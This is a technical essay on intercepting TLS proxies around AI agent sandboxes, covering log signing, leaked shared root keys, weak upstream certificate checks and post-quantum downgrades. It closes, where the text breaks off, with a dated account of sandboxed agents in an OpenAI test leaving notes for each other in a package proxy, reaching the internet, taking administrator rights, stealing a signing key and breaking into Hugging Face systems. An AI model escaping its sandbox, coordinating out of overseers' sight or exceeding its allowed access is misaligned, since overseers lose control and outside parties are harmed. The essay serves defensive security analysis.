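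Signing a log makes later changes to it detectable. The logging machine can chain entries with a hash function H, which produces a short fingerprint of any data. For entry *e_n* it computes *h_n* = H(*h_(n−1)*, *e_n*), so each fingerprint depends on every entry so far. It signs the latest fingerprint at regular intervals, for example every minute, and stores a copy elsewhere. If someone later alters entry 500, the fingerprints from *h_500* onwards no longer match the signed ones. Neither GitHub nor Nous Research describes signing its records.

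The key that signs the log has to be outside the sandbox, or the agent could alter the history and sign the new version. Preferably, the key should also be on a different machine from the proxy. A signature shows that an entry hasn't changed since the logging machine signed it, but not that the entry was true or that nothing is missing. An intruder who takes over the proxy can submit false entries from then on, or stop sending them. If the proxy numbers its entries and reports at regular intervals even when idle, a skipped number or missed report is a sign that entries may be missing.

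A thief who uses the interception key elsewhere may leave no trace in the proxy's log, because the diverted traffic never reaches the proxy. The operator would need records from another part of the network to detect this. The public logs that help website owners find wrongly issued certificates wouldn't normally help, since they cover public CAs and not private interception roots.

Records are also of little use if nobody reads them. The earliest incident Anthropic reported dated from April 2026, but the company found the incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs during the tests would have revealed the problem sooner. It now asks evaluators to run a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and to end the test if the model exceeds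 its permitted scope.

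## Root certificates whose private keys became public

Companies have exposed more real computers to forged certificates than the 20,000 laptops in the example above. In four well-documented cases, the company put the same private key on every device or in every copy of its software, so nobody had to break into a server to steal it. Two of the companies weren't trying to inspect traffic.

### Cyberoam's shared appliance key

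Cyberoam sold network appliances that companies used to inspect their employees' encrypted traffic. In June 2012 a user in Jordan reported a fake certificate for the website of the Tor Project, which makes anonymity software. According to Runa Sandvik (2012) in *Security vulnerability found in Cyberoam DPI devices (CVE-2012-3372)*, a Cyberoam appliance was intercepting the user's connection, although the Tor Project first thought that someone had tricked Cyberoam into issuing the certificate.

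Customers had to install Cyberoam's root in their browsers to avoid certificate warnings. Laurie (2012), in *Cyberoam advisory*, calls this the only legitimate way to use such a device. But Cyberoam's support page offered the same root to every customer, and the certificates showed that the appliance signed with the root's own key rather than an intermediate. Laurie and Sandvik could therefore infer, without opening an appliance, that every one contained the same private key. Anyone with a Cyberoam appliance could impersonate websites to another customer's employees, and anyone who extracted the key could do so without the appliance.

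The user in Jordan noticed the interception only because their browser did not trust Cyberoam's root. An employee whose company had installed the root would have seen no warning.

According to SecurityWeek's *Cyberoam Closes SSL Hole After Key Leaked Online*, Cyberoam replied that its appliances process traffic in real time without storing it, so one appliance could not be used to intercept another's data. This did not address the risk, because a forger needs the key, not stored traffic. In an email quoted in iTnews' *Cyberoam hacked private key posted online*, a Cyberoam employee conceded only a "theoretical possibility" that someone could extract the key. An anonymous poster published the key within days.

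The appliances already had a command to generate a unique CA. Cyberoam first alerted customers to the command, then remotely generated new keys on all the remaining appliances. The new keys protected customers from the old one only if they also removed the old root from their browsers, as Laurie had advised, because a browser would keep trusting the old root after the appliance's key changed.

### Superfish on Lenovo laptops

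In August 2014, Lenovo began selling laptops in the United States with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program from a company called Superfish, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*. When a shopper pointed at a picture of a product, the program displayed advertisements for similar products.

Lenovo wanted the advertisements to work in every browser, including on encrypted pages, so Superfish added a component from another company, Komodia, that ran an intercepting proxy on the laptop itself. Every laptop had the same interception root and the same private key, protected by the same password, which was Komodia's name. On 19 February 2015, the security researcher Robert Graham reported in Errata Security's *Extracting the SuperFish certificate* that he had cracked the password and could use the key to intercept Lenovo owners'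 encrypted traffic on a café's wireless network.

More than 750,000 people in the US bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery, and over half of them got the version with the root certificate. In September 2014, a security researcher warned Lenovo about how the program handled encrypted sites. Lenovo began installing a version without the root that December, but according to the FTC it did not update the laptops it had already sold or stop shipping laptops with the old version. Shops were still selling some of these in June 2015.

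Lenovo's *SuperFish Vulnerability* (2015) says that Superfish switched off its servers in January, "effectively disabling SuperFish for all products in the market". That may have stopped the advertisements, but it did not prevent the use of forged certificates, which depended only on the root certificate and its private key.

CISA's *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing* warned that uninstalling VisualDiscovery did not remove its root certificate. An owner who did only that would still have been open to attack. Lenovo released a tool that removed both, and CISA also pointed users to separate instructions for Mozilla's programs, which have their own trust stores.

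Other products used Komodia's component, and eWeek's *Komodia SSL Holes Could Affect Dozens of Web Products Besides Superfish* reported the same mistakes in it. According to Team Poppyseed's *TLS Interception and SSL Inspection*, Komodia later changed the component to create a unique certificate and a random password for each installation.

Lenovo settled with the FTC and 32 states in 2017. It agreed to get customers' consent before installing such software and to run an externally audited software security programme for 20 years. In its complaint, the FTC faulted Lenovo for approving Komodia's component without asking about its security, even after Superfish had warned that antivirus companies might block it. An operator who adopts third-party sandbox software with built-in interception could make the same mistake.

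### Dell and Sennheiser

Dell began installing a root certificate called eDellRoot on some of its computers in August 2015, six months after the Superfish disclosures. According to SecurityWeek's *Root Certificate Shipped With Dell PCs Poses Serious Risk*, it was meant to let support staff quickly identify a customer's computer model. The certificate belonged to a support program called Dell Foundation Services. CERT/CC's *Dell Foundation Services installs root certificate and private key (eDellRoot)* (2015) warned that it came with its private key.

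Several people found the root independently in November 2015. *Dude, You Got Dell'd* describes how Kemp, Davidov and Lady found it on a laptop they had just bought for another project. Nobody seems to have published a count of the affected computers, but Kemp and colleagues found some evidence of the software's spread by searching a scan of the internet for a second certificate that the software installed alongside the root. Machines at 24 addresses around the world were using the second certificate, and at least one was an industrial control system.

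The support program accepted queries about the computer only if they carried a valid signature, and Dell did not ship the key for making those signatures. Dell could evidently keep a private key to itself, but it did not do so with the key that allowed anyone holding it to impersonate any website.

If the owner deleted only eDellRoot, the support program reinstalled it, so the owner also had to remove the component responsible. Kemp and colleagues warned that a factory reset would bring back both. Dell released a removal tool, and Microsoft marked the root as untrusted in a list that most Windows computers download automatically. CERT/CC's *Dell System Detect installs root certificate and private key (DSDTestProvider)* (2015) describes a second Dell root that also came with its private key. The same Microsoft update covered that root.

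The headphone maker Sennheiser had a similar problem with HeadSetup, a program that connects its headsets to telephone services running in a web browser. The browser would connect to the program only over trusted TLS, even though both were on the same computer, so HeadSetup needed a certificate for `127.0.0.1`, the address a computer uses for itself.

Security consultants Hans-Joachim Knobloch and André Domnick found the certificate in July 2018 while looking through the trust stores of their own computers. They report in *Certificate Management Vulnerability in Sennheiser HeadSetup* (2018) that HeadSetup 7.3 installed it as a root able to sign for any site. Every installation included the same private key, stored in the same folder as the certificate. Sennheiser had encrypted the key, but the program contained what was needed to decrypt it. As a test, they forged a certificate covering Google's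 sites, and a browser on an affected computer accepted it.

Newer versions of HeadSetup used a different root, whose private key Sennheiser apparently kept secret. But neither updating nor uninstalling the program removed the old root, which is valid until January 2027. A computer that had ever run version 7.3 would therefore have stayed vulnerable for years. Sennheiser released an update that removes the vulnerable certificates, according to Engadget (2018). Microsoft (2018) also withdrew trust from both roots, which protected people who didn't install the update.

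Neither Dell nor Sennheiser needed a CA for what it was doing. Knobloch and Domnick recommended that HeadSetup create a new key for each installation and a certificate that covers only `127.0.0.1` and cannot sign other certificates. A thief with that key could impersonate only the user's own computer. An intercepting proxy can't be limited to a single address.

### Intermediates from public CAs

These roots worked only on machines where somebody had installed them, whereas the intermediate certificate that Trustwave issued for interception would have worked on most devices in the world.

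The key to Trustwave's intermediate certificate does not seem to have leaked. In a statement now on LevelBlue's website, Trustwave said that a single corporate customer used the certificate on its internal network to look for data leaks. A hardware security module stored the intermediate's key and generated the private key for each impersonated site, so the customer could not copy either. Trustwave had also audited the customer's security before issuing the certificate. Most of the agent systems described above protect their interception keys less well.

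Mozilla's users were still alarmed, and one asked for Trustwave's roots to be removed from Firefox. In the Mozilla Bugzilla discussion, *Remove Trustwave Certificate(s) from trusted root certificates*, one participant argued for removal because Trustwave had known the customer would impersonate sites it did not own. Another suspected that other CAs had done the same and saw little benefit in punishing only Trustwave. The outside auditor had reviewed how Trustwave issued the certificate but not how the customer used it.

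Mozilla blocked the intermediate and an earlier version of it, but kept Trustwave's roots. It also wrote to the other CAs. In *Message to Certificate Authorities about Subordinate CAs*, Nightingale (2012) hoped that frank communication would make harsher action unnecessary. Mozilla's message, as quoted in Cryptography Engineering's *An update on the TLS MITM situation* (2012), gave CAs until 27 April 2012 to revoke any similar intermediates and destroy the hardware modules that held their keys. After that date, Mozilla might remove the root of any CA whose intermediate was found in an interception system, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on LWN's *Mozilla's message to certificate authorities* (2012). Most CAs replied that they had nothing to revoke, but according to Cryptography Engineering, some of these relied on a contract to prevent misuse.

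In 2015, browser makers penalized the Chinese CA CNNIC over an intermediate certificate it had issued to an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings. MCS had put its private key in an intercepting proxy, which produced certificates for Google's sites. Google stopped trusting CNNIC's roots in Chrome, with a temporary exception for existing certificates, and Mozilla rejected new certificates from CNNIC.

A private root doesn't expose outsiders in this way, but browsers check such roots less strictly.

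### Why misuse of a local root is hard to see

Certificate pinning, which some browsers build in for certain sites, can expose a forged certificate even when a trusted CA has signed it. Kemp and colleagues credit Chrome's pins with detecting forged certificates that were apparently used to spy on people in Iran. Chrome's pins for Google's sites would also have rejected the certificates from the MCS Holdings proxy.

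Chrome ignores its pins when a certificate chains to a root that a user, administrator or program has added to the computer. Firefox does the same by default. If MCS Holdings had installed a private root on its employees' computers, Chrome would have accepted the proxy's certificates for Google. Knobloch and Domnick suggested that pins in some versions of Chrome might protect Google's sites from a HeadSetup forgery, but Chrome's exception for added roots makes that unlikely.

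The other defence is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't request. Chrome and Safari reject certificates from public CAs without evidence of logging, and desktop Firefox has done so since version 135, released in 2025. None of these browsers requires that evidence for certificates that chain to locally added roots. A forger couldn't normally log such a certificate anyway, because the logs accept only certificates that chain to roots on their own lists.

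Without these exceptions, corporate inspection would break on every pinned site, and companies would have to publish the names of their internal servers. Browser makers also argue, in reasoning similar to microsandbox's, that anyone able to add a root already controls the computer. Lenovo and Dell did have that control, but a person in a café with a copy of the key would benefit from the exceptions without having it.

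A forgery made with a leaked local key is therefore hard to notice. The forger's encrypted connection to the site may look like any other, and the victim's browser shows its connection as secure. Knobloch and Domnick counted two to five extra clicks to find the root's name, and the victim would also have to know that the name was wrong.

It is hard to say how much harm these keys did. Microsoft's HeadSetup advisory lists no known exploitation, but Microsoft had few ways to find out. The FTC's complaint mentions that some Lenovo owners reported bank and credit card fraud within months of buying their laptops. It does not show that forged certificates were the cause, and with hundreds of thousands of owners, some would have suffered fraud anyway.

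The exceptions weaken an agent's security less than a person's, because many of the programs an agent uses, including command-line tools such as curl and git, don't normally check pins or public logs, even for certificates from public CAs.

### What a fresh key for each sandbox would fix

With Cyberoam, Superfish, eDellRoot and HeadSetup, a key copied from one machine worked against all the others. Giving each sandbox its own root and key would fix this fault. An operator can check for it without access to any private key by starting two sandboxes and comparing the public keys in their root certificates. If the public keys match, so do the private keys. Comparing only the certificates' names or fingerprints could miss the problem, because certificates can differ even when they contain the same key.

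Separate roots are harder to block. Microsoft could block eDellRoot on most Windows computers with a single update because the root was the same on all of them. If Dell had created a different root for each computer, a stolen key would have threatened only one owner, but Microsoft would have had no single certificate to block. This difficulty hardly matters for sandboxes that the operator deletes after each task, but an operator who keeps them for months needs a record of which root each one trusts.

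Deleting each sandbox after its task also deals with long-lived root certificates and uninstalls that leave them behind, both of which were common in inspection products. *Killed by Proxy* (de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan) examined 14 antivirus and parental-control products for Windows in 2015. The products' root certificates were valid for one to 20 years, and 11 of the 14 for ten years. One product added its root certificate when the user first switched on filtering and never removed it, even after the user uninstalled the program.

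Deleting a root works only if it isn't stored anywhere else. Dell's factory reset restored eDellRoot because the original software included its installer. An operator who builds an interception root into a sandbox image would have the same problem, because every new sandbox would trust the old root. Generating the root at startup avoids this, as long as the operator leaves it out of any snapshot.

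Giving each installation a unique key still leaves the private key on the same machine as the programs that trust it. De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan considered two kinds of attacker. The first controls the network and has a key taken from another copy of the product, so unique keys stop this attacker. The second can also run ordinary programs on the victim's computer and may be able to read the key there, even if it is unique. Some products encrypted the key themselves, but the researchers got around the two main methods without administrator rights. They did need those rights to get keys from Windows' own protected storage.

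An agent that can run code starts in the second attacker's position, and in many sandboxes it also has administrator rights. If the operator generates a new key for every task but runs the proxy inside the sandbox, the agent can probably read each new key as easily as the last.

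## How inspection products weakened the connections they re-encrypted

Keeping the interception key safe does not protect the connection from the proxy to the real server. US-CERT's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a US government alert from March 2017, warned that clients can't verify the real server's certificate themselves, so they must rely on whatever checks the proxy performs.

If a proxy doesn't verify certificates properly, an attacker between it and GitHub can impersonate GitHub with a self-signed certificate. On a direct connection, curl would reject that certificate because no CA has vouched for it. The proxy accepts it, then signs its own certificate for `github.com` and presents that to the agent's program, which trusts it. The attacker doesn't need the interception key, and also receives the real token if the proxy injects credentials.

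In three studies published between 2016 and 2018, researchers examined how well inspection products protected this connection. Most of the products did worse than the browsers behind them.

### Detecting interception from the website's side

A website can often tell that a proxy opened a connection. Browsers and proxies send slightly different ClientHello messages, and a browser gives its name in the User-Agent header of each HTTP request. A proxy usually forwards that header but uses its own TLS software to connect to the website. If the header names Firefox but Firefox can't produce the handshake, the request has probably passed through a proxy.

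In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Durumeric, Ma and colleagues applied this idea to 7.75 billion handshakes from Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare's network. They looked mainly for features that the named browser had never had, because a missing feature might only mean that the user had switched it off. For example, none of the four major browsers ever supported the TLS extension Heartbeat, yet 82% of the intercepted connections offered it.

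They then graded each intercepted handshake and compared that grade with the one for the browser's own handshake. An A meant the connection was as good as a modern browser's, a C meant a known attack would work, and an F meant an active attacker could intercept and decrypt the traffic. The last column of the table is the product of the first two percentages.

| Where | Intercepted | Of those, weaker than the browser's own | Of those, graded F | Weakened share of all connections |
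|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 4.9% |

The paper's introduction gives higher shares of weakened connections (97%, 32% and 54%), but its detailed breakdown of grades adds up to the figures in the table. Earlier measurements by other researchers found interception on only 0.2% and 0.4% of connections.

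These numbers are rough. Cloudflare's raw interception rate was 31% because many bots claim to be browsers. Durumeric and colleagues therefore kept only traffic from large US networks that mainly serve end users. Nearly half of the intercepted Firefox clients used a TLS library on Android, mostly on mobile networks, and the researchers couldn't identify the app responsible, so the Firefox row is a poor guide to corporate inspection.

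The method also misses proxies that copy the browser's handshake. Those are probably among the better proxies, so the reported share of weakened connections may be too high. On the other hand, a handshake doesn't show whether the proxy checks certificates. Durumeric and colleagues could count failures to check only for products they recognised, so they probably missed some of the worst connections.

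Corporate appliances did especially badly. Some add an identifying header, and among shopping-site connections with such headers, 62.3% were weaker and 58.1% earned an F. *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, a later summary by Bursztein, one of the researchers, applies the 62.3% figure to the shopping sites as a whole, but it covers only the appliances.

Interception also strengthened 4.1% of the intercepted connections at the shopping sites and 14.0% of those at Cloudflare, mainly when the proxy's software was more modern than an old browser behind it.

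Fisher and Valenta later built a public detector on the same principle. In March 2019 it classed 18.6% of requests to Cloudflare as intercepted, excluding requests without a recognisable browser name. A counting method closer to the 2017 study's gave a rate of 11.3%, so interception had hardly become more common.

An agent that drives a real browser behind a proxy could trigger the same kind of detector. Fisher and Valenta suggest that servers use mismatches to identify suspicious clients, so some sites might challenge or block such an agent even though its operator has done nothing wrong.

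### Testing the products themselves

Durumeric and colleagues also installed inspection products and graded their default settings. Of 12 corporate appliances, one earned an A, six a C and five an F. Of 20 antivirus and similar products, two earned an A, eight a C and ten an F. Even the products with an A lacked some of the browsers' extra protections, such as Certificate Transparency checks.

De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan had found similar problems in 2015. Twelve of the 14 Windows products whose keys they examined also intercepted traffic. Eight of these were antivirus programs and four were parental-control programs. They set up a web server with nine certificates, each with a different fault, such as a wrong name or a bad signature. Only Kaspersky's and Net Nanny's proxies caught all nine, and both then left the decision to the user. Three others accepted nearly everything. Four products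 let an attacker impersonate any website as soon as the user installed them, and two more did so once the user turned on filtering.

Some faults appeared only under certain conditions. One version of Kaspersky's product skipped certificate checks for at least a minute after Windows started, and accepted every certificate once the trial licence had expired. Kaspersky fixed the licence fault within months, but customers with expired licences stayed exposed because they no longer received automatic updates.

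In *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018) studied corporate appliances, where one faulty proxy can affect thousands of people. They tested 13 with default settings in 2017 and 2018. Each test used three virtual machines: one with a browser, one with the appliance, and one with a web server that presented faulty certificates.

They ran 32 certificate tests after confirming that Firefox rejected every faulty certificate. For most tests, they also added their own CA to the appliance's trust store. Otherwise, an appliance might have rejected a certificate only because its issuer was untrusted, which would not have shown whether it detected the fault being tested.

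The results were poor:

- Four appliances checked no certificates by default. On one of them, the checks stayed off even after the researchers had turned them on in the settings.
- A fifth accepted self-signed certificates.
- Eleven accepted certificates signed with MD5, a hash function that attackers can exploit to forge certificates.
- Only three checked whether a CA had revoked a certificate.
- All 13 accepted a certificate that broke a name constraint in the intermediate above it.

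Three appliances also had the same interception key in every copy, like Cyberoam's.

### What each fault lets an attacker do

Missing certificate checks are the most serious fault because websites can't compensate for them. They let an attacker on the upstream path impersonate any site. A partial check may be almost as bad. BullGuard's proxy seemed to compare the issuer's name without verifying the issuer's signature, so an attacker could create a CA with a familiar name and use it to sign certificates.

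Ten of the 12 Windows proxies and four of the 13 appliances accepted upstream certificates signed with their own interception keys. A proxy has no reason to do this, since it makes those certificates only for its own clients. The fault would be particularly serious for an agent's operator if the proxy injects credentials, because an attacker who had stolen the interception key and was on the upstream path could impersonate GitHub to the proxy and collect real tokens instead of placeholders.

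Old protocol versions and ciphers let an attacker force a connection to use weak encryption and then break it. The FREAK and Logjam attacks, for example, use keys that were deliberately kept short to comply with 1990s US export rules. Other attacks recover a login cookie, which lets the attacker take over the user's session. Half of the 12 Windows proxies still supported SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS that browsers had disabled by default.

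These attacks work only if the website also accepts the weak settings. In August 2015, about 8.5% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable to FREAK. As Fisher and Valenta point out, a server that refuses weak settings protects its visitors from many of these risks, even when a proxy offers them. Far fewer servers accept weak settings today, so this part of the old results probably overstates the current danger.

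Outdated software also leads a proxy to trust the wrong CAs. In 2015, BullGuard's trust store appeared to date from May 2009. It still contained the root of DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that browsers had stopped trusting after a break-in in 2011. An appliance from Untangle rejected self-signed certificates but trusted an old test root with a 512-bit key. Waked and colleagues estimated that an attacker could break this key in under four hours. An attacker who did so could impersonate any site to every copy of the appliance.

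Many proxies also hid the problem from the user. Net Nanny's proxy supported nothing newer than TLS 1.0 when connecting to websites but used TLS 1.2 with the browser, so the browser showed the newer version. Four appliances accepted website certificates with breakable 512-bit keys and replaced them with 2048-bit ones. A modern browser connecting directly would have refused the original certificates.

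Two appliances, from Sophos and Trend Micro, blocked bad certificates but showed an error page with a link to continue anyway. An agent might follow the link because it seems to be the next step in the task.

### How vendors and US-CERT responded

Some vendors fixed their products after Durumeric and colleagues reported the faults. Avast removed broken ciphers from its Mac software, and Fortinet patched its appliance against Logjam. Several other companies replied that secure configuration was the customer's responsibility. One company would not accept a report without a product serial number.

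Waked and colleagues retested six appliances after reporting faults in them, and concluded that the reports had limited effect. Cisco's newer version accepted expired intermediate certificates that the older one blocked. Netgate, which makes pfSense, told them that it opposed TLS interception in principle but included the feature because customers often asked for it. Bursztein says that inspection products lack the automatic updates that browsers have, so even a finished fix may not reach customers.

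US-CERT advised organisations to weigh the benefits of inspecting traffic against the risks, and to test any inspection product they used with badssl.com, a public site with deliberately faulty TLS settings. If a client refuses one of the site's faulty certificates when connecting directly, it should also fail to connect through the proxy.

### Whether a better proxy solves the problem

A defender of interception can reply that the flaws in these products don't prove the design is bad. A few products in the same studies did well, and a proxy can run the same checks as a browser. Developers also have safer defaults now, because the standard TLS clients in Go, Python and Node.js verify certificates unless the developer turns verification off. OpenSSL, which many of the Windows products used, left more of that work to the developer.

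De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan describe how a proxy could avoid misleading its clients about the strength of a connection. Let *V_c*, *V_p* and *V_s* be the newest TLS versions that the client, proxy and server support, and let *C_c*, *C_p* and *C_s* be their sets of ciphers. The steps are:

1. The proxy reads the client's ClientHello before answering it.
2. It offers the server only what it and the client both support: version min(*V_c*, *V_p*) and the ciphers in *C_c* ∩ *C_p*.
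3. The server chooses version min(*V_c*, *V_p*, *V_s*) and one of the offered ciphers that it also supports.
4. The proxy uses the same version and cipher with the client.

If the client and server support TLS 1.3 but the proxy supports only TLS 1.2, both connections use 1.2, and the client can at least see that. To avoid any loss, the proxy has to support everything the client does, so its developers have to keep up with every browser and tool that connects through it.

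A careful proxy can improve on a direct connection. A script that skips certificate checks would accept an impostor if it connected directly, but a proxy that checks certificates properly would reject the impostor. The script's own connection to the proxy would still be unverified.

Safe defaults can still fail, particularly in code that handles proxies. OSV's *GHSA-wfr5-454p-mjc2* (2026) describes a monitoring component that stopped checking certificates whenever someone configured a proxy. OSV's *GHSA-vmh5-mc38-953g* (2026) reports that undici, an HTTP client for Node.js, silently ignored a developer's TLS settings for the destination when the connection used a SOCKS5 proxy. Neither program intercepts traffic, but both show how a less common code path can skip a check that works elsewhere.

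Interception carries other risks even when the upstream checks are good. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) describes Stork, a research prototype that intercepts traffic on the user's own computer. Its developers followed published recommendations and generated a separate key on each machine, but they still call the added root "the main risk introduced by our design". In a finished product, they would avoid interception by building the feature into the browser or operating system.

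The reply is therefore right about upstream checks, since a proxy doesn't have to weaken the connection. But an operator can't assume that a particular proxy avoids the old faults just because its developers could have avoided them.

### Post-quantum key exchange

A newer way for a proxy to weaken a connection involves quantum computers. A powerful enough one could break the key exchanges that TLS has traditionally used, including Diffie–Hellman. According to Netskope (2026), which sells traffic inspection, today's quantum computers can't do this, but an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it once a better one exists. An access token that expires in an hour would be worthless by then, but source code or medical records might still be valuable.

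Many programs now use a hybrid key exchange, which combines a traditional method with one designed to resist quantum computers, so an attacker has to break both. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found that 49.3% of the key exchanges it covered were hybrid. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026), a study of email, notes that only TLS 1.3 supports these exchanges. A proxy limited to TLS 1.2 therefore can't use them.

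Some inspection products have deliberately removed post-quantum protection. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Post-Quantum Cryptography Detection and Control*, a manual for version 11.1 of its firewall software, the firewall looks for post-quantum methods in the ClientHello of any connection it is going to decrypt. The company's *Traceability and Control of Post-Quantum Cryptography in Decryption* explains that the firewall then deletes them, so the client has to use a traditional method. If the client offers only post-quantum methods, the firewall drops the connection. Traffic the administrator has exempted from decryption keeps its post-quantum protection. Later versions may behave differently.

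Other vendors have moved from breaking or downgrading these connections to supporting them:

- pjang, a Fortinet employee writing on the company's community site, described failures in one of its inspection modes after Chrome, Edge and Firefox adopted the new method. Fortinet's *Hybrid post-quantum cryptography in SSL deep inspection in flow mode* announced support in version 7.6.5.
- In Fortinet's other inspection mode, the firewall used to downgrade the key exchange. Fortinet's *Hybrid PQC support in proxy mode SSL deep inspection* says that it now supports the hybrid method.
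- Zscaler's inspection service gained support in February 2026, according to Macaraeg, Madiraju and Singh (2026), in *Future-Proof Your Security with the First Quantum-Ready Security Service Edge (SSE)*.
- Netskope announced support in August 2026.

These are the vendors' own statements, and nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how often inspection still removes post-quantum protection. About half of connections may lack that protection even without inspection, because the website or the client doesn't support it.

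A product that supports hybrid key exchange may not use it on both connections. Netskope explains that its proxy negotiates each connection separately and falls back to a traditional method where necessary. An agent's program could therefore have a hybrid connection to the proxy while the proxy has a traditional one to the website. The connection to the website usually matters more for an agent, because it crosses the internet, while the connection to the proxy may never leave the host.

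An agent proxy may offer hybrid post-quantum key exchange without any effort by its developer. *Please ensure your servers can handle "post-quantum" STARTTLS*, a mailing-list message, reports that clients built on OpenSSL 3.5 offer it by default. It makes the ClientHello larger, often too large for one network packet, and some inspection devices handle that badly. An agent proxy that works well on its own might therefore time out behind an older corporate gateway.

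### What the public record says about agent proxies

No one appears to have published an audit of the upstream checks in the proxies that agent systems use, or to have repeated the three older studies on current corporate products. Some developers, such as Capsem's, document their checks, but documentation is weak evidence. One appliance in the study by Waked and colleagues shipped with a shared key, although according to its manual each installation would have a new one.

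The closest thing to a test result is a flaw in Coder's AI Bridge Proxy that became public in July 2026. Coder provides remote development environments, and the proxy handles requests from AI tools. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55436 Detail*, the proxy accepted any certificate when it connected to Coder's own server. Its developers had built it on a Go library called goproxy and left certificate verification off by default. They set up a secure connection only for customers who had configured an upstream proxy.

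Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56080 · Coder · Coder* (2026) reports that an attacker could have intercepted Coder session tokens, users' API keys for model providers, and complete requests and responses. The attacker would have needed to be between the proxy and the Coder server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55436* (2026) notes that installations running both on the same machine were effectively safe. Coder has fixed the flaw.

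The flaw shows that a developer can still ship a proxy with the most serious of the old faults, even in a language whose standard library checks certificates by default, though one case can't show how common the problem is.

### What a fair test would cover

The older studies provide most of the method. A tester would run the proxy exactly as its documentation recommends, with a server under the tester's control upstream, and then send requests from the programs that agents actually use, such as curl, git, Python and Node.js. The test should cover at least the following:

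- **Faulty certificates.** These should include self-signed, expired and revoked certificates, wrong names, bad signatures, unknown issuers and broken name constraints.
- **The proxy's own signature.** The upstream server should present a certificate signed with the interception key, and the proxy should refuse it.
- **Injected credentials.** The server should record whether a dummy token arrives over any connection that the proxy ought to have refused.
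- **Connection settings.** The tester should record which TLS versions, ciphers and post-quantum methods the proxy offers upstream, and whether the client sees the same ones.
- **The trust store.** The tester should check how old the list of CAs is and how the proxy updates it.
- **Unusual conditions.** The tester should repeat the main checks just after startup, after a change of settings, with a second proxy upstream, and for WebSocket connections. Kaspersky's and Coder's faults both depended on conditions like these.

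A proxy's connection should be compared with the one the same program would make directly. Chrome checks more than curl does, so a proxy that only matches curl would weaken an agent's browser but not its command-line tools. A proxy should also reject a bad certificate itself instead of passing the fault on to the client. Waked and colleagues counted passing it on as a failure because not every client is as careful as a modern browser. That concern certainly applies to a script an agent has just written.

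Several testing mistakes can make a proxy look better or worse than it is. Some proxies cache a site's certificate, so Waked and colleagues had to create a new root key for each test on two appliances. Others let some traffic through without decrypting it, so the result comes from the client's own check. The tester can rule this out by visiting a valid page and confirming that the interception root signed its certificate. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025), which describes security tests that run inside a browser, warns that the reverse can happen when a proxy replaces a faulty certificate with one the browser trusts, so that the result reflects the proxy instead of the browser.

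An operator can run a simpler version of this test from inside a sandbox with badssl.com. The site must first be on the proxy's list of approved hosts. Otherwise the proxy will block every test page because of its hostname, and even a proxy that checks no certificates will appear to pass.

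## When the proxy itself is attacked

An intercepting proxy can check every upstream certificate correctly and still have a flaw that lets an intruder take it over. The intruder can then read the decrypted traffic, steal the proxy's real tokens, and get certificates signed even if a hardware module holds the interception key. The intruder can also use the proxy's route to the internet, which may be the most useful gain if the intruder is a sandboxed agent.

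The agent's code can send the proxy any data. A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic has to parse little of it, mainly the CONNECT message and perhaps the ClientHello. An intercepting proxy also has to process the rest of the handshake, several versions of HTTP, compressed bodies and WebSocket messages, as well as replies from websites, some of which an attacker may control. The code that an attacker can reach through these inputs is the proxy's attack surface, and a bug anywhere in it could let the attacker take control of the proxy.

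Taking over a proxy is different from sending harmful requests through a working one, because the proxy's rules no longer apply.

### The package proxy at OpenAI

In mid-2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, so OpenAI let the agents install any software they needed through a package proxy, a server that downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, identified the proxy as JFrog's Artifactory.

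In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the package proxy the agents' only permitted way onto the network. OpenAI's technical report calls it the principal way out, since some workloads also had a web cache. The dates below come from that report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
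|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note in the package proxy asking other agents for a missing file. Others later found such notes and added their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package proxy. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised access around this time. |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the package proxy. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the package proxy and resumed testing. |
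| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for test answers. |
| 13 July | Agents obtained the key that signed the package proxy's administrator tokens. |
| 19 July | Agents running a different model found the key and became administrators again. An alert led OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face and cut off access to the package proxy, which it then removed. |
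| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement. |

Most of what is known about the package proxy comes from OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators spent six days at the company, but they studied the agents' behaviour rather than the network. One of them, Greenblatt, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message channel between 7 and 13 July.

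OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the package proxy to explore the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Green also criticises the July rebuild for leaving a known flaw in the server's operating system unpatched.

### What carries over to an inspection proxy

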